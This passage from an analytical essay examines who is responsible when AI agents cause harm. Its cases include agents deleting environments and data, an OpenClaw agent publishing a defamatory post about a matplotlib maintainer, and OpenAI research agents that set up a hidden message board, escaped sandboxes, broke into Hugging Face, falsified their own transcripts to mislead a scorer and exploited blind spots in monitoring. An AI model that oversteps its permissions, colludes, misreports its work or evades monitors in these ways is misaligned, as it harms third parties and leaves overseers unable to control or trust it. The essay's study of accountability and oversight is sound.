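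Amazon is right that the deletion needed the excessive access, and that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But a person fixing a bug in a billing tool would seldom think of deleting the whole environment. Anthropic's records support the critics. Agents used by its employees have deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and have tried to alter a production database. Another agent, which needed only read access to billing, tried to get full administrative control. These incidents don't prove that agents make such mistakes more often than engineers, because nobody has published comparable rates, but they do suggest that permissions that are safe for a cautious employee may be too wide for an agent that inherits them. Amazon both employed the user and chose to let Kiro inherit the user's permissions, so blaming "user error" still left most of the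 responsibility with Amazon.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named the suspicion behind this dispute. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest person absorbs the blame for an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention to them hid the role of the people who had designed the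 control room and neglected the maintenance.

Two later works apply the idea to AI. In its discussion of "liability sinks", *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often just the easiest person to sue, and that drivers who agree to take over from a self-driving car at any moment often get too little time to do it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" lets AI providers shift liability to their users. The experiment with the testers makes that a serious worry, because if 86 per cent of people approve a dangerous command in the middle of a long session, a record of their approval is weak evidence that they had any real control.

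The term fits only when a person had little control and was blamed anyway. The Kiro case fits only partly. Whoever configured the role had real control over it, while the engineer who started Kiro may not have known how much the role permitted. Amazon's wording protected a product it sells, much as Elish would predict, but the company named no engineer and changed its own procedures. In March 2026, replying to another Financial Times report, this one about outages of its online shop, Amazon conceded that in one incident its systems had let a user's error do more damage than they should have.

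Crane had little control over what the token could do, since Railway had set its permissions. Some of the blame still fell on him, because Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributed the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts in which the agent found the token by itself, although somebody at PocketOS had left it there. Crane blamed the "systemic failures" of his suppliers, as Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported, and Railway changed its service. An employee who had typed the same request might have fared worse, since Crane owned the company and told the story first.

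Yue chose the agent, the computer and the inbox, and she made a mistake by moving from a test inbox to a real one without narrowing the agent's permissions. The headline of PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* blamed the whole incident on "a rookie error", but Yue was not responsible for the way the software shortened its own history and dropped her instruction. Once the deletions began, she was entitled to stop the agent but had no way to do so from where she was.

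## The matplotlib affair, 2026: an agent whose operator was not watching

Summer Yue was watching when her agent began deleting emails, and she could reach the computer it ran on. In the same month, February 2026, another agent built on the same software, OpenClaw, published an attack on a man its operator had never dealt with. The operator said they had not read the post before it appeared. The man could not stop the agent or find out who ran it.

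The agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. His four-post account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, ends with a post that quotes at length from a statement by the agent's anonymous operator. Shambaugh was writing about an attack on himself, and nobody has been able to verify the operator's statement.

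### A rejected change

OpenClaw is free software that anyone can run at home. It connects a language model of the user's choice to messaging services, files and a scheduler, so the agent can work day and night. The agent in this case was called MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. It sent matplotlib a pull request, a proposed code change that the maintainers can accept or refuse. The change was meant to make one part of the library slightly faster.

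Willison (2026) noted in *12th February 2026* that the request responded to a task marked "Good first issue". Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer describing and measuring it than writing the code would have taken. The maintainers keep such tasks for beginners, who learn how the project works by doing them. For any new code, the maintainers also require a human who can show that they understand it. Shambaugh closed the request and saw this as routine.

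The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him by name of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* dates the incident to 11 February. The agent had searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him, and the post mixed what it found with invented details. The agent linked to the post in its pull request discussion. It later apologised there and on its blog, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

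The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have accepted the change from anyone. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its blog without the rest of the discussion. That figure is his rough impression, but it suggests that the post could persuade people who saw nothing else.

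### What the operator did

GitHub's public records show that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening until Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh considered this pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that the software was running by itself, but it doesn't show who decided on the attack, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any point.

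The operator came forward about six days after the attack and described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs in such software, fix them and submit the fixes, and to schedule its own reminders for almost everything. The agent used separate accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's own files. The virtual machine protected the operator's data but not the people the agent dealt with. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it less likely that any of them would notice a problem.

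The operator supervised the agent through messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also told it to blog frequently so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. The blog served as the operator's log, but the public could read each entry as soon as the operator could. If the agent had written the same text to a private file, the operator could have found and deleted it the next morning without Shambaugh ever knowing.

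The operator denied ordering the attack. Shambaugh quotes the operator as saying "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also treats the statement as a denial. When the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator told it to act more professionally, and said they did nothing else.

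Shambaugh considered three explanations and put odds on them.

| Explanation | His odds | Some of the evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review | 75% | It produced long, researched posts faster than a person could; it apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout, and stayed silent for six days |
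| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and there was no agent | 5% | Nobody had seen an attack like this before, and people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents |

These are one man's estimates, though he knew the evidence well and did not pick the explanation that would make the operator look worst. He argued that the answer matters little to the public, since easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. But it matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, because if the operator ordered the attack, they used a program to harass someone and are clearly responsible.

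The operator never explained why they left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to end it. He asked them to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. By the time he published his fourth post, the account had become inactive. Outsiders could not tell whether the operator had ended the process, paused it or revoked its GitHub credentials. Anyone who still has the agent's files could start it again under another name.

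### A description that changes what it describes

An OpenClaw agent gets its character from a text file called SOUL.md, written in ordinary English. The software adds this file to the model's input on every turn, along with other files that cover the agent's operating instructions, its tools and its user. Both the person who sets up the agent and the agent itself can edit SOUL.md, and the standard version contains an invitation for the agent to do so.

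| | OpenClaw's standard file | MJ Rathbun's file |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You're becoming someone" | "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" |
| Opinions | Have opinions | Have strong opinions and stop hedging |
| Obstacles | Be resourceful before asking | Try to work it out first, then ask if stuck |
| Changes to the file | The agent should update it as it learns who it is, and tell the user about any change | The same |

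MJ Rathbun's file also had a passage headed "Don't stand down", about not letting humans or AI bully it, and another about championing free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

Rewriting the manual for most software, such as Knight Capital's router, doesn't change how the software behaves. A newcomer can read SOUL.md as documentation, to learn what sort of agent this is supposed to be. But the file is also part of the input from which the model produces its next action, so changing the description is likely to change the behaviour too. Unlike a manual, which goes out of date when the program changes and nobody updates it, SOUL.md stays current as a record of what the model was given. It doesn't show what the model will do with that input, which depends on training that the operator cannot inspect.

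The file also had no reliable history. The operator did not know when the passages on standing down and free speech had appeared or changed. The operator may have written them, or the agent may have added them after spending time on Moltbook. Shambaugh noticed that some lines have a person's spelling mistakes while others look like a model's prose, and thought the file was probably a mixture. Provenance is the only one of the six questions Ding and colleagues would ask about a stored item that nobody can answer here. Keeping a dated copy of each version, as programmers routinely do with code, would have answered it with little effort. The file included a request that the agent report its changes, but this was a weak substitute because it depended on the agent to comply and on the operator to pay attention.

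### Could a reader have seen it coming?

Shambaugh finds it easy to see a connection between SOUL.md and the attack. The file's instructions were to hold strong opinions, call things out and never stand down, and the agent called him out after he refused its work. But he was struck most by how ordinary the file is. It contains none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get round a model's safety training. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who called the configuration very tame and pointed out that nobody had told the agent to be malicious.

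Both observations are fair, and the disagreement is partly about how specific a prediction must be to count as foresight. Hardly anyone reading the file in January would have predicted a researched essay about a matplotlib volunteer's psychology, but a careful reader could have predicted that the agent would eventually be rude to someone who rejected its code. The operator seems to have imagined something milder, since their statement described the worst case as maintainers having to close a pull request and block the account.

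That estimate left out the blog. The file describes an abrasive character, which would be harmless in an agent whose drafts waited for approval. The danger came from also giving the agent a public website, the names of real people and an instruction not to ask. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires reading its description together with its permissions. The one rule that might have prevented the attack, about not being an asshole, was just another sentence in the model's input, and no separate program enforced it.

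Operators also have to reread the file. If the agent added "Don't stand down" in its second week, an operator who had read the file carefully only on the first day would have missed it.

### Agents of Chaos

Testing can reveal things that reading does not. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on six OpenClaw agents that ran in a laboratory for two weeks in February while twenty AI researchers interacted with them. The researchers made ordinary requests and also tried to make the agents fail. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a lasting memory and its own virtual machine, which ran around the clock. The agents had email accounts and could talk to people on Discord, a chat service. They could run any command on their machines, in some cases with full administrator rights, and could edit their own operating instructions.

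The paper describes eleven cases of failure. In some, agents obeyed people who were not their owners. An agent's owner is the person who set it up and can change or revoke its permissions. Agents also got into loops and started background jobs with no end condition, which used up computing resources until someone intervened. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed it had not. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

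Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses, and a single example is enough to establish one, so their cases do not show how often such failures happen. The paper also includes attempts that the agents resisted. Still, the false reports are a problem for anyone who supervises an agent by reading what it writes about its own work, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

The researchers placed their agents at level 2 on an autonomy scale from 0 to 5, which means they could carry out well-defined tasks. Level 3 also requires an agent to recognise when a situation is beyond it and hand over to a person, which these agents could not reliably do. MJ Rathbun's file included an instruction to ask if it was stuck, but that is of little use to an agent that doesn't recognise when it should ask, and the operator had discouraged questions anyway.

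Contrary to the popular picture of OpenClaw agents, the ones in the paper seldom did much on their own. They kept asking for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and people started most of their actions. Faulty scheduling software explains some of this, but the pattern continued after the researchers upgraded it. Getting an agent to run by itself took explicit instructions, rather like programming. If MJ Rathbun was similar, the operator had to create its independence by having it schedule its own work and telling it to stop asking.

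### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described the underlying problem more than twenty years earlier, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). In his view, we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if they could know how it would behave and had some control over it. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for misuse, and the manufacturer is responsible if it fails during correct use. But when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that neither can fairly be held responsible or liable for the learned behaviour, even if it hurts someone. He thought society would have to give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility could not close.

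How well Matthias's gap fits MJ Rathbun depends on who wrote the agent's character file. The models' weights presumably did not change while the agent used them, so it did not learn quite as Matthias had in mind. But if the agent rewrote its own character after reading other agents' posts, the result was much the same. If the operator wrote the combative lines, this looks more like ordinary carelessness. Nobody can tell which happened without a history of the file, so part of the gap is a missing record that the operator could have kept.

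The usual reply to Matthias is that whoever starts an unattended process is responsible for leaving it unattended. The operator could not have predicted this particular post, but they knew they could not predict what the agent would write, which was a reason to read its posts before they went out. On this view, the operator is to blame for the earlier decision to leave the agent unattended, which they fully understood and controlled. The reply is convincing here because the agent did report to the operator, and the operator told it not to.

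If the fault lies in not watching, then the many other people who let OpenClaw agents run with little supervision that month were also at fault, and MJ Rathbun's operator was unlucky as well as careless. That seems right as far as blame goes, but it is no reason to leave Shambaugh without a remedy. Someone who takes a risk that many others also take can still be asked to repair the damage that results.

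In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent excused operators on the grounds that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, but an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. The comment also claimed that the agent had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against taking it too seriously. The argument is wrong anyway, because an operator can end the process, revoke the agent's credentials or hold its posts for approval. Requiring approval would have stopped the attack.

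### Keepers of animals

The law on animals is a much older model for holding people responsible for behaviour they could not predict. In Roman law, the owner of an animal that did damage had to pay for the damage or hand over the animal. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is liable for the damage it does, however carefully they guarded it. A dog's keeper is liable, roughly speaking, if that particular dog had a tendency that made the damage likely and the keeper knew about it. Americans sometimes call the traditional version of this the "one-bite rule", because the owner learns from the first bite that the dog is dangerous.

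These rules answer half of Matthias's argument, because they let a legal system make someone pay for behaviour they could not predict without judging them wicked. They do not establish that the keeper deserves blame, so a person who thinks the responsibility gap is about blame may feel that the law leaves it open. For someone in Shambaugh's position, making the keeper pay may be enough.

A court that took the comparison seriously would have to decide whether an agent is more like a tiger or a dog. If it is like a dog, what the operator knew matters. Before February 2026, an operator could have argued that agents of this kind had no record of attacking people, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier case outside the laboratory. That argument is now harder to make. Unlike a dog owner, an operator can also open a file and read a description of the agent's temperament.

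The comparison also fails in other ways. The Roman option of handing over the animal would be worthless when an agent's owner can keep a copy. A breeder has some influence on how a dog turns out, but the company that trains a model and the developers who write the standard SOUL.md probably have more, and a rule aimed only at keepers would not cover them. Above all, people can usually trace a dog to its owner. Shambaugh had to ask online whose agent this was, and the person who answered did not give a name.

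### Care without control

Matplotlib's maintainers fit the definition of stewardship closely. They look after software that thousands of people depend on and anyone may copy, and most of them maintain code written mostly by other people. They have to judge new code, help newcomers and keep the library working. Agents had recently added to that work by sending many poor contributions, so the maintainers had begun to require that a human understand each change.

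The maintainers had authority only over the project. They could refuse the agent's code, block its account from their pages and explain their rules. Shambaugh wrote his reply to the agent mainly for other agents that might read the page later. But the maintainers could not take down the blog post, end the process or read SOUL.md. Shambaugh could only appeal publicly to the operator, promise them anonymity, and ask everyone else who ran an OpenClaw agent to check on it.

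Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account, so that people who searched for his name would find both versions. He already knew how these agents worked, and he had earlier removed his personal details from commercial databases and frozen his credit reports. He expected that most people would be less prepared. Elish wrote about operators who are blamed for machines they barely control, but Shambaugh drew some of the criticism in this case without having any control over the agent.

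Shambaugh wrote that no central actor can shut down agents like this one, since they run free software on private computers. GitHub could still have stopped this agent from publishing, because its blog posts, comments and pull requests all went through GitHub's command-line tool, as Shambaugh later pointed out. GitHub could have suspended the account's ability to post and kept the existing pages visible as the record he wanted. The program would have kept running with nowhere to publish, at least until the agent or its operator opened another account.

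A platform that does this must decide whose complaint to believe, and it may silence an account that merely annoyed someone. Shambaugh wanted rules that would make agents traceable to their operators and require platforms to enforce this. Without such rules, matplotlib could require a person to be responsible for each change to its code, but not for a post about its maintainer.

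## OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026: warnings, logs and a shutdown that took ten days

MJ Rathbun's operator was one anonymous person who had told the agent to stop asking questions, whereas OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had security staff on call, automatic alarms and detailed records of what its agents did. In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training nevertheless began passing each other messages without permission and reaching the internet from computers the company had meant to seal off. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this behaviour three times before the break-in, but they did not link their agents to it until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

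The fullest account is a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post from the same day, is shorter and in places franker. The third main source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

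Most of the activity came from agents running one research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to measure the model's full capabilities. It relied on sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep an agent from reaching the internet or other agents. OpenAI owned the model and ran the test, so unlike the wholesaler's purchasing team, it had the right to stop either one.

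### Who knew what

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not get a file it needed for its task. It left a note in an internal service that OpenAI's agents shared, asking whether any other agent had it. Agents in other runs found notes like this and added their own, and the service became a message board. The table lists what people at OpenAI noticed after that, according to OpenAI's report.

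| Date | Who | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using the message board, and internet access that OpenAI did not allow | OpenAI has not explained |
| 27 June | On-call staff | An alert, which they traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders | The service had crashed, and agents had gained an administrator's control over it | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
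| 7 July | OpenAI | The service was working again, with new restrictions | Resumed its security tests |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in the day before | Asked whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Incident responders | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the shared service | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
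| 20 July | Incident responders | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | Told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |

The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it at the time. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about it as a worried customer. The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI on 20 July by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the address of OpenAI's internal service in its own investigation.

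The responders on 5 July were right to preserve the service's storage as evidence, close the route the agents had used and report the flaw to the company that makes the software. But they treated the incident as a fault in a service, so once they had repaired the service, restarting the tests seemed reasonable. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI restarted its tests with the same model after two days, whereas AWS's engineers kept their automation off for about eight days after the DynamoDB outage, until they had found the fault and fixed it everywhere.

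The two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August describe the warnings slightly differently. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it writes that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on were a cause of the incident. The blog post's wording is better, because staff had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access about six weeks before the break-in.

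### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, which large teams build partly from components that other people made. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' practice of claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

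Many people inside and outside OpenAI contributed to the break-in. Some at OpenAI trained the model to be persistent, others gave all the agents the same credential for the shared service, and others ran the test without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI had automatic monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they did not cover these tests. The shared service, which another firm had written, contained unknown flaws, and so did Hugging Face's systems. Some of Hugging Face's users had left their credentials where anyone could find them.

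The ExploitGym test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had acknowledged that some tasks might be impossible. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A persistent agent with an impossible task was the most likely to look for a way round it, but the people who chose the tasks were presumably not thinking about the network, which others looked after.

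Most of these decisions are easy to defend one at a time. For example, researchers have a good reason to measure a dangerous ability without safeguards if the sandbox holds. The design decisions behind the DynamoDB outage were also easy to defend individually, but OpenAI's staff, unlike the engineers in that case, had warnings. These were scattered. The team in late May knew about the messages and the internet access. The on-call staff in June knew that agents in a security test were using the message board. The responders in July knew that agents had taken over the service. Anyone who knew all three facts would have had reason to suspect that the agents would look for another route once the old one closed. The June staff identified the message board eight days before the July incident began, but the leaders did not know about it because the information was not passed on.

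Thompson argued that individuals in such cases are still responsible for their own contributions, depending on what they did and what they knew. He rejected both the idea that the person at the top must always take all the blame and the idea that the whole organisation shares it equally. On his view, the advice of 27 June is the easiest decision to judge, because identifiable people had correctly worked out what the agents were doing but thought the run could continue.

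OpenAI has since promised to clarify "decision rights", including who may pause or end an activity, which suggests that the on-call staff had no clear authority to stop an expensive experiment. Knight's engineers were in a similar position in 2012. A good share of the blame therefore belongs to whoever left that authority vague, since it could have been settled calmly months earlier.

An agent cannot compensate Hugging Face or rewrite OpenAI's procedures, and treating one as a culprit would repeat the habit of blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum warned about. The agents' behaviour did resemble that of people in a group who come to feel that somebody else has taken responsibility. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. In extracts that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Another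 stopped before a step it had recognised as outside its task, then carried on when a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents declined to take part.

### Seventy thousand messages

OpenAI's records contained the agents' doubts all along. A log helps a steward only if someone records events accurately, reads the record and understands it. OpenAI did much better at some of these steps than at others.

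METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. It also had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The table estimates how long one person would need to read everything once, assuming thirty seconds for each message or file and two hours for each transcript.

| Material | Number | Time for each | Total | Forty-hour weeks |
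|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and files | 70,000 | 30 seconds | about 583 hours | over 14 |
| Transcripts | 1,300 | 2 hours | 2,600 hours | 65 |

Thirty seconds per message is probably too short, because many of the messages are strings of capital letters, abbreviations and underscores that a newcomer cannot follow. Even at that speed, one person can read only 120 messages an hour, and the agents posted an average of more than 550. Keeping up would have taken five people reading day and night, and even they would have fallen behind on 11 July, when the agents were busiest.

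Three people, two from METR and one from Redwood, carried out the investigation and spent a total of six days at OpenAI over three visits. If all three had read messages for eight hours on each of those days, they would have finished about a quarter of the messages and none of the transcripts. They instead delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The agents used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, so they presumably ran on OpenAI's own models.

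OpenAI kept fairly good records. The message board and the agents' reasoning survived in a form that outsiders could study, and the agents often stated their intentions openly in that reasoning. However, the material METR received lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and METR had to reconstruct when many of the events happened.

More worryingly, some agents falsified their own records. They believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task properly, so they tried to make the transcripts misleading. METR found that they had succeeded in parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. If that share holds for the whole set, about 90 transcripts were affected. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. The two statements are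 hard to reconcile. Perhaps OpenAI meant that no agent altered an entry after the system had recorded it, while METR counted entries that were misleading when the agent produced them.

Seven per cent of the transcripts contained small inaccuracies. The rest can still be useful, but an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not influence, such as those kept by a separate machine. The false reports in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory were a simpler version of the same problem.

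Hardly anyone read the records in time. One person could have read all 97 of Knight's warning emails in a short sitting, but nobody could have read everything at OpenAI, so the company needed either automatic monitors or a rule for choosing what people should look at. It had automatic monitors for many training runs and for most of its employees' use of coding agents, but acknowledges that it had not switched them on for the tests in which the agents broke out.

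Understanding what had happened took longest. The term "PHASEONE" appeared in many messages, and METR's investigators at first thought it was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, in mid-August, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. They still do not know why many agents stopped early on 12 July.

OpenAI and METR also gave different explanations for the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. OpenAI came closer to METR's view in its blog post, where it wrote that most of the agents already had the correct answer but thought the scorer would reject it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so days of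 work on the attack could not have improved their scores.

The difference affects what OpenAI should repair. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could store the answers somewhere safer. But an agent that already has an answer and treats the scorer as unreliable will keep looking for ways to satisfy the scorer, so it needs an acceptable way to report that its task is broken. OpenAI says it is now training models to report broken tasks and to stop safely when a task is impossible. Laws that require companies to keep logs would not have settled which explanation was right.

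### Using AI to read the logs

Since people cannot keep up, OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. GPT-5.6 Sol was the second model involved in the break-in, in a smaller role. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. These examine the agent's reasoning and actions, and alert people if they find a likely violation.

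OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot. That is a substantial cost at this scale of testing, but reading by hand is not a realistic alternative.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system to see whether it would have helped. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar kind of incident, because OpenAI had spent weeks studying this one and had been improving its monitors' ability to spot that kind of behaviour.

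A second incident, in September, is better evidence. Another research model exploited a configuration error during training and reached the internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Nobody had prepared the system for that particular episode. In late May, by contrast, people had seen internet access that they knew was forbidden, but OpenAI did not stop the agents until July.

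Monitors can have blind spots that their owners do not know about. On 22 October METR and Redwood published a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The review found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

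An AI model reading transcripts can also misinterpret them, as METR's own experience suggests. Such errors are a bigger problem when investigating why the agents acted as they did than when raising an alarm. A person can check the passage that triggered an alarm, but someone relying on an AI summary of 1,300 long transcripts may not know which parts to check.

### What METR could examine

OpenAI first disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry were pressing for a fuller explanation. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to say that METR and Redwood were carrying out an outside assessment.

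The terms of that assessment are open to criticism. OpenAI set the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Its scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. METR was therefore not asked to examine what happened to the warning in late May or how OpenAI carried out the shutdown. The advice of 27 June fell within the dates, but METR's questions were about the agents' conduct, not the staff's. The public has only OpenAI's account of who knew what.

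OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. METR took no payment, but the free credits were valuable, and its work depends on good relations with the companies it assesses.

METR addressed much of this itself. It said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report notes. It acknowledged that concern about how companies would react had influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions, because a company that regrets inviting outside investigators may not invite them again, but it stands by its findings. It also pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice, once to clarify the data and once to fill gaps that METR had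 complained about, and had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

That is a good defence of the findings about the agents, which METR could check against a large amount of raw material, but it does not apply to the questions METR was never asked to investigate. The SEC could ask who at Knight had received the 97 emails because it had legal powers over the company. METR was at OpenAI by invitation and had no such powers.

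### Finding every running copy

The alert that exposed the agents came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The test was relatively easy to stop because it had a name, ExploitGym, and by 20 July OpenAI had blocked anyone from starting it again. Responders also deleted 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Marta left one service account behind at the wholesaler, and nobody had noticed it in three months.

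Stopping the model took longer, because other projects at OpenAI were using it or its relatives. OpenAI gives these dates.

| Date in July | What OpenAI stopped | What was still running |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs | Some of those runs, and the model's other work |
| 20 | All new ExploitGym runs | The model's other work |
| 23 | All work with the model's family, according to reports inside the company | Training or use of the model or its derivatives, and one checkpoint |
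| 25 | All training and inference related to the model and its derivatives | The checkpoint |
| 29 | The checkpoint, which belonged to the same family | Nothing from this family that OpenAI has reported |

Inference means running a trained model to produce output. OpenAI does not explain why anything was left to stop on 25 July if all the work had ended by 23 July. Perhaps the staff who reported on the 23rd had counted only the main projects and not models derived from the original. They had certainly missed the checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. OpenAI describes it as "low-traffic", and a copy that handles few requests is easy to overlook if people search for busy models.

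OpenAI took ten days to stop everything because it lacked a complete list of where its own model was running, not because the agent hid itself. It controlled the computers, outside security experts were helping, and executives received regular reports. A steward who wants to be able to stop a system has to keep a list of where it runs before an emergency, and the staff member who reports that everything has stopped needs a way to check.

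OpenAI ended processes and revoked credentials, which are two of the five things "shutdown" can mean. It did not report deleting any weights. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them. Keeping the weights lets researchers study what went wrong, but somebody has to look after them indefinitely and prevent anyone from running them without permission.

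### What the clean-ups left behind

When OpenAI rebuilt the shared service on 5 and 6 July, it accidentally wiped the message board. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours later, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new message board.

The rebuild had removed the messages but not the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the forbidden internet access were available. Training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after breaking out of their tasks' limits. The tendency to look for other agents was by then part of the weights, so cleaning the service could not remove it, and it reappeared in the next test.

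On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain an administrator's control. OpenAI says this second model belongs to the same family as Astra, its next major model, but had different later training. The second model did not need to have taken part in the earlier attack, because the earlier agents had already done part of the work.

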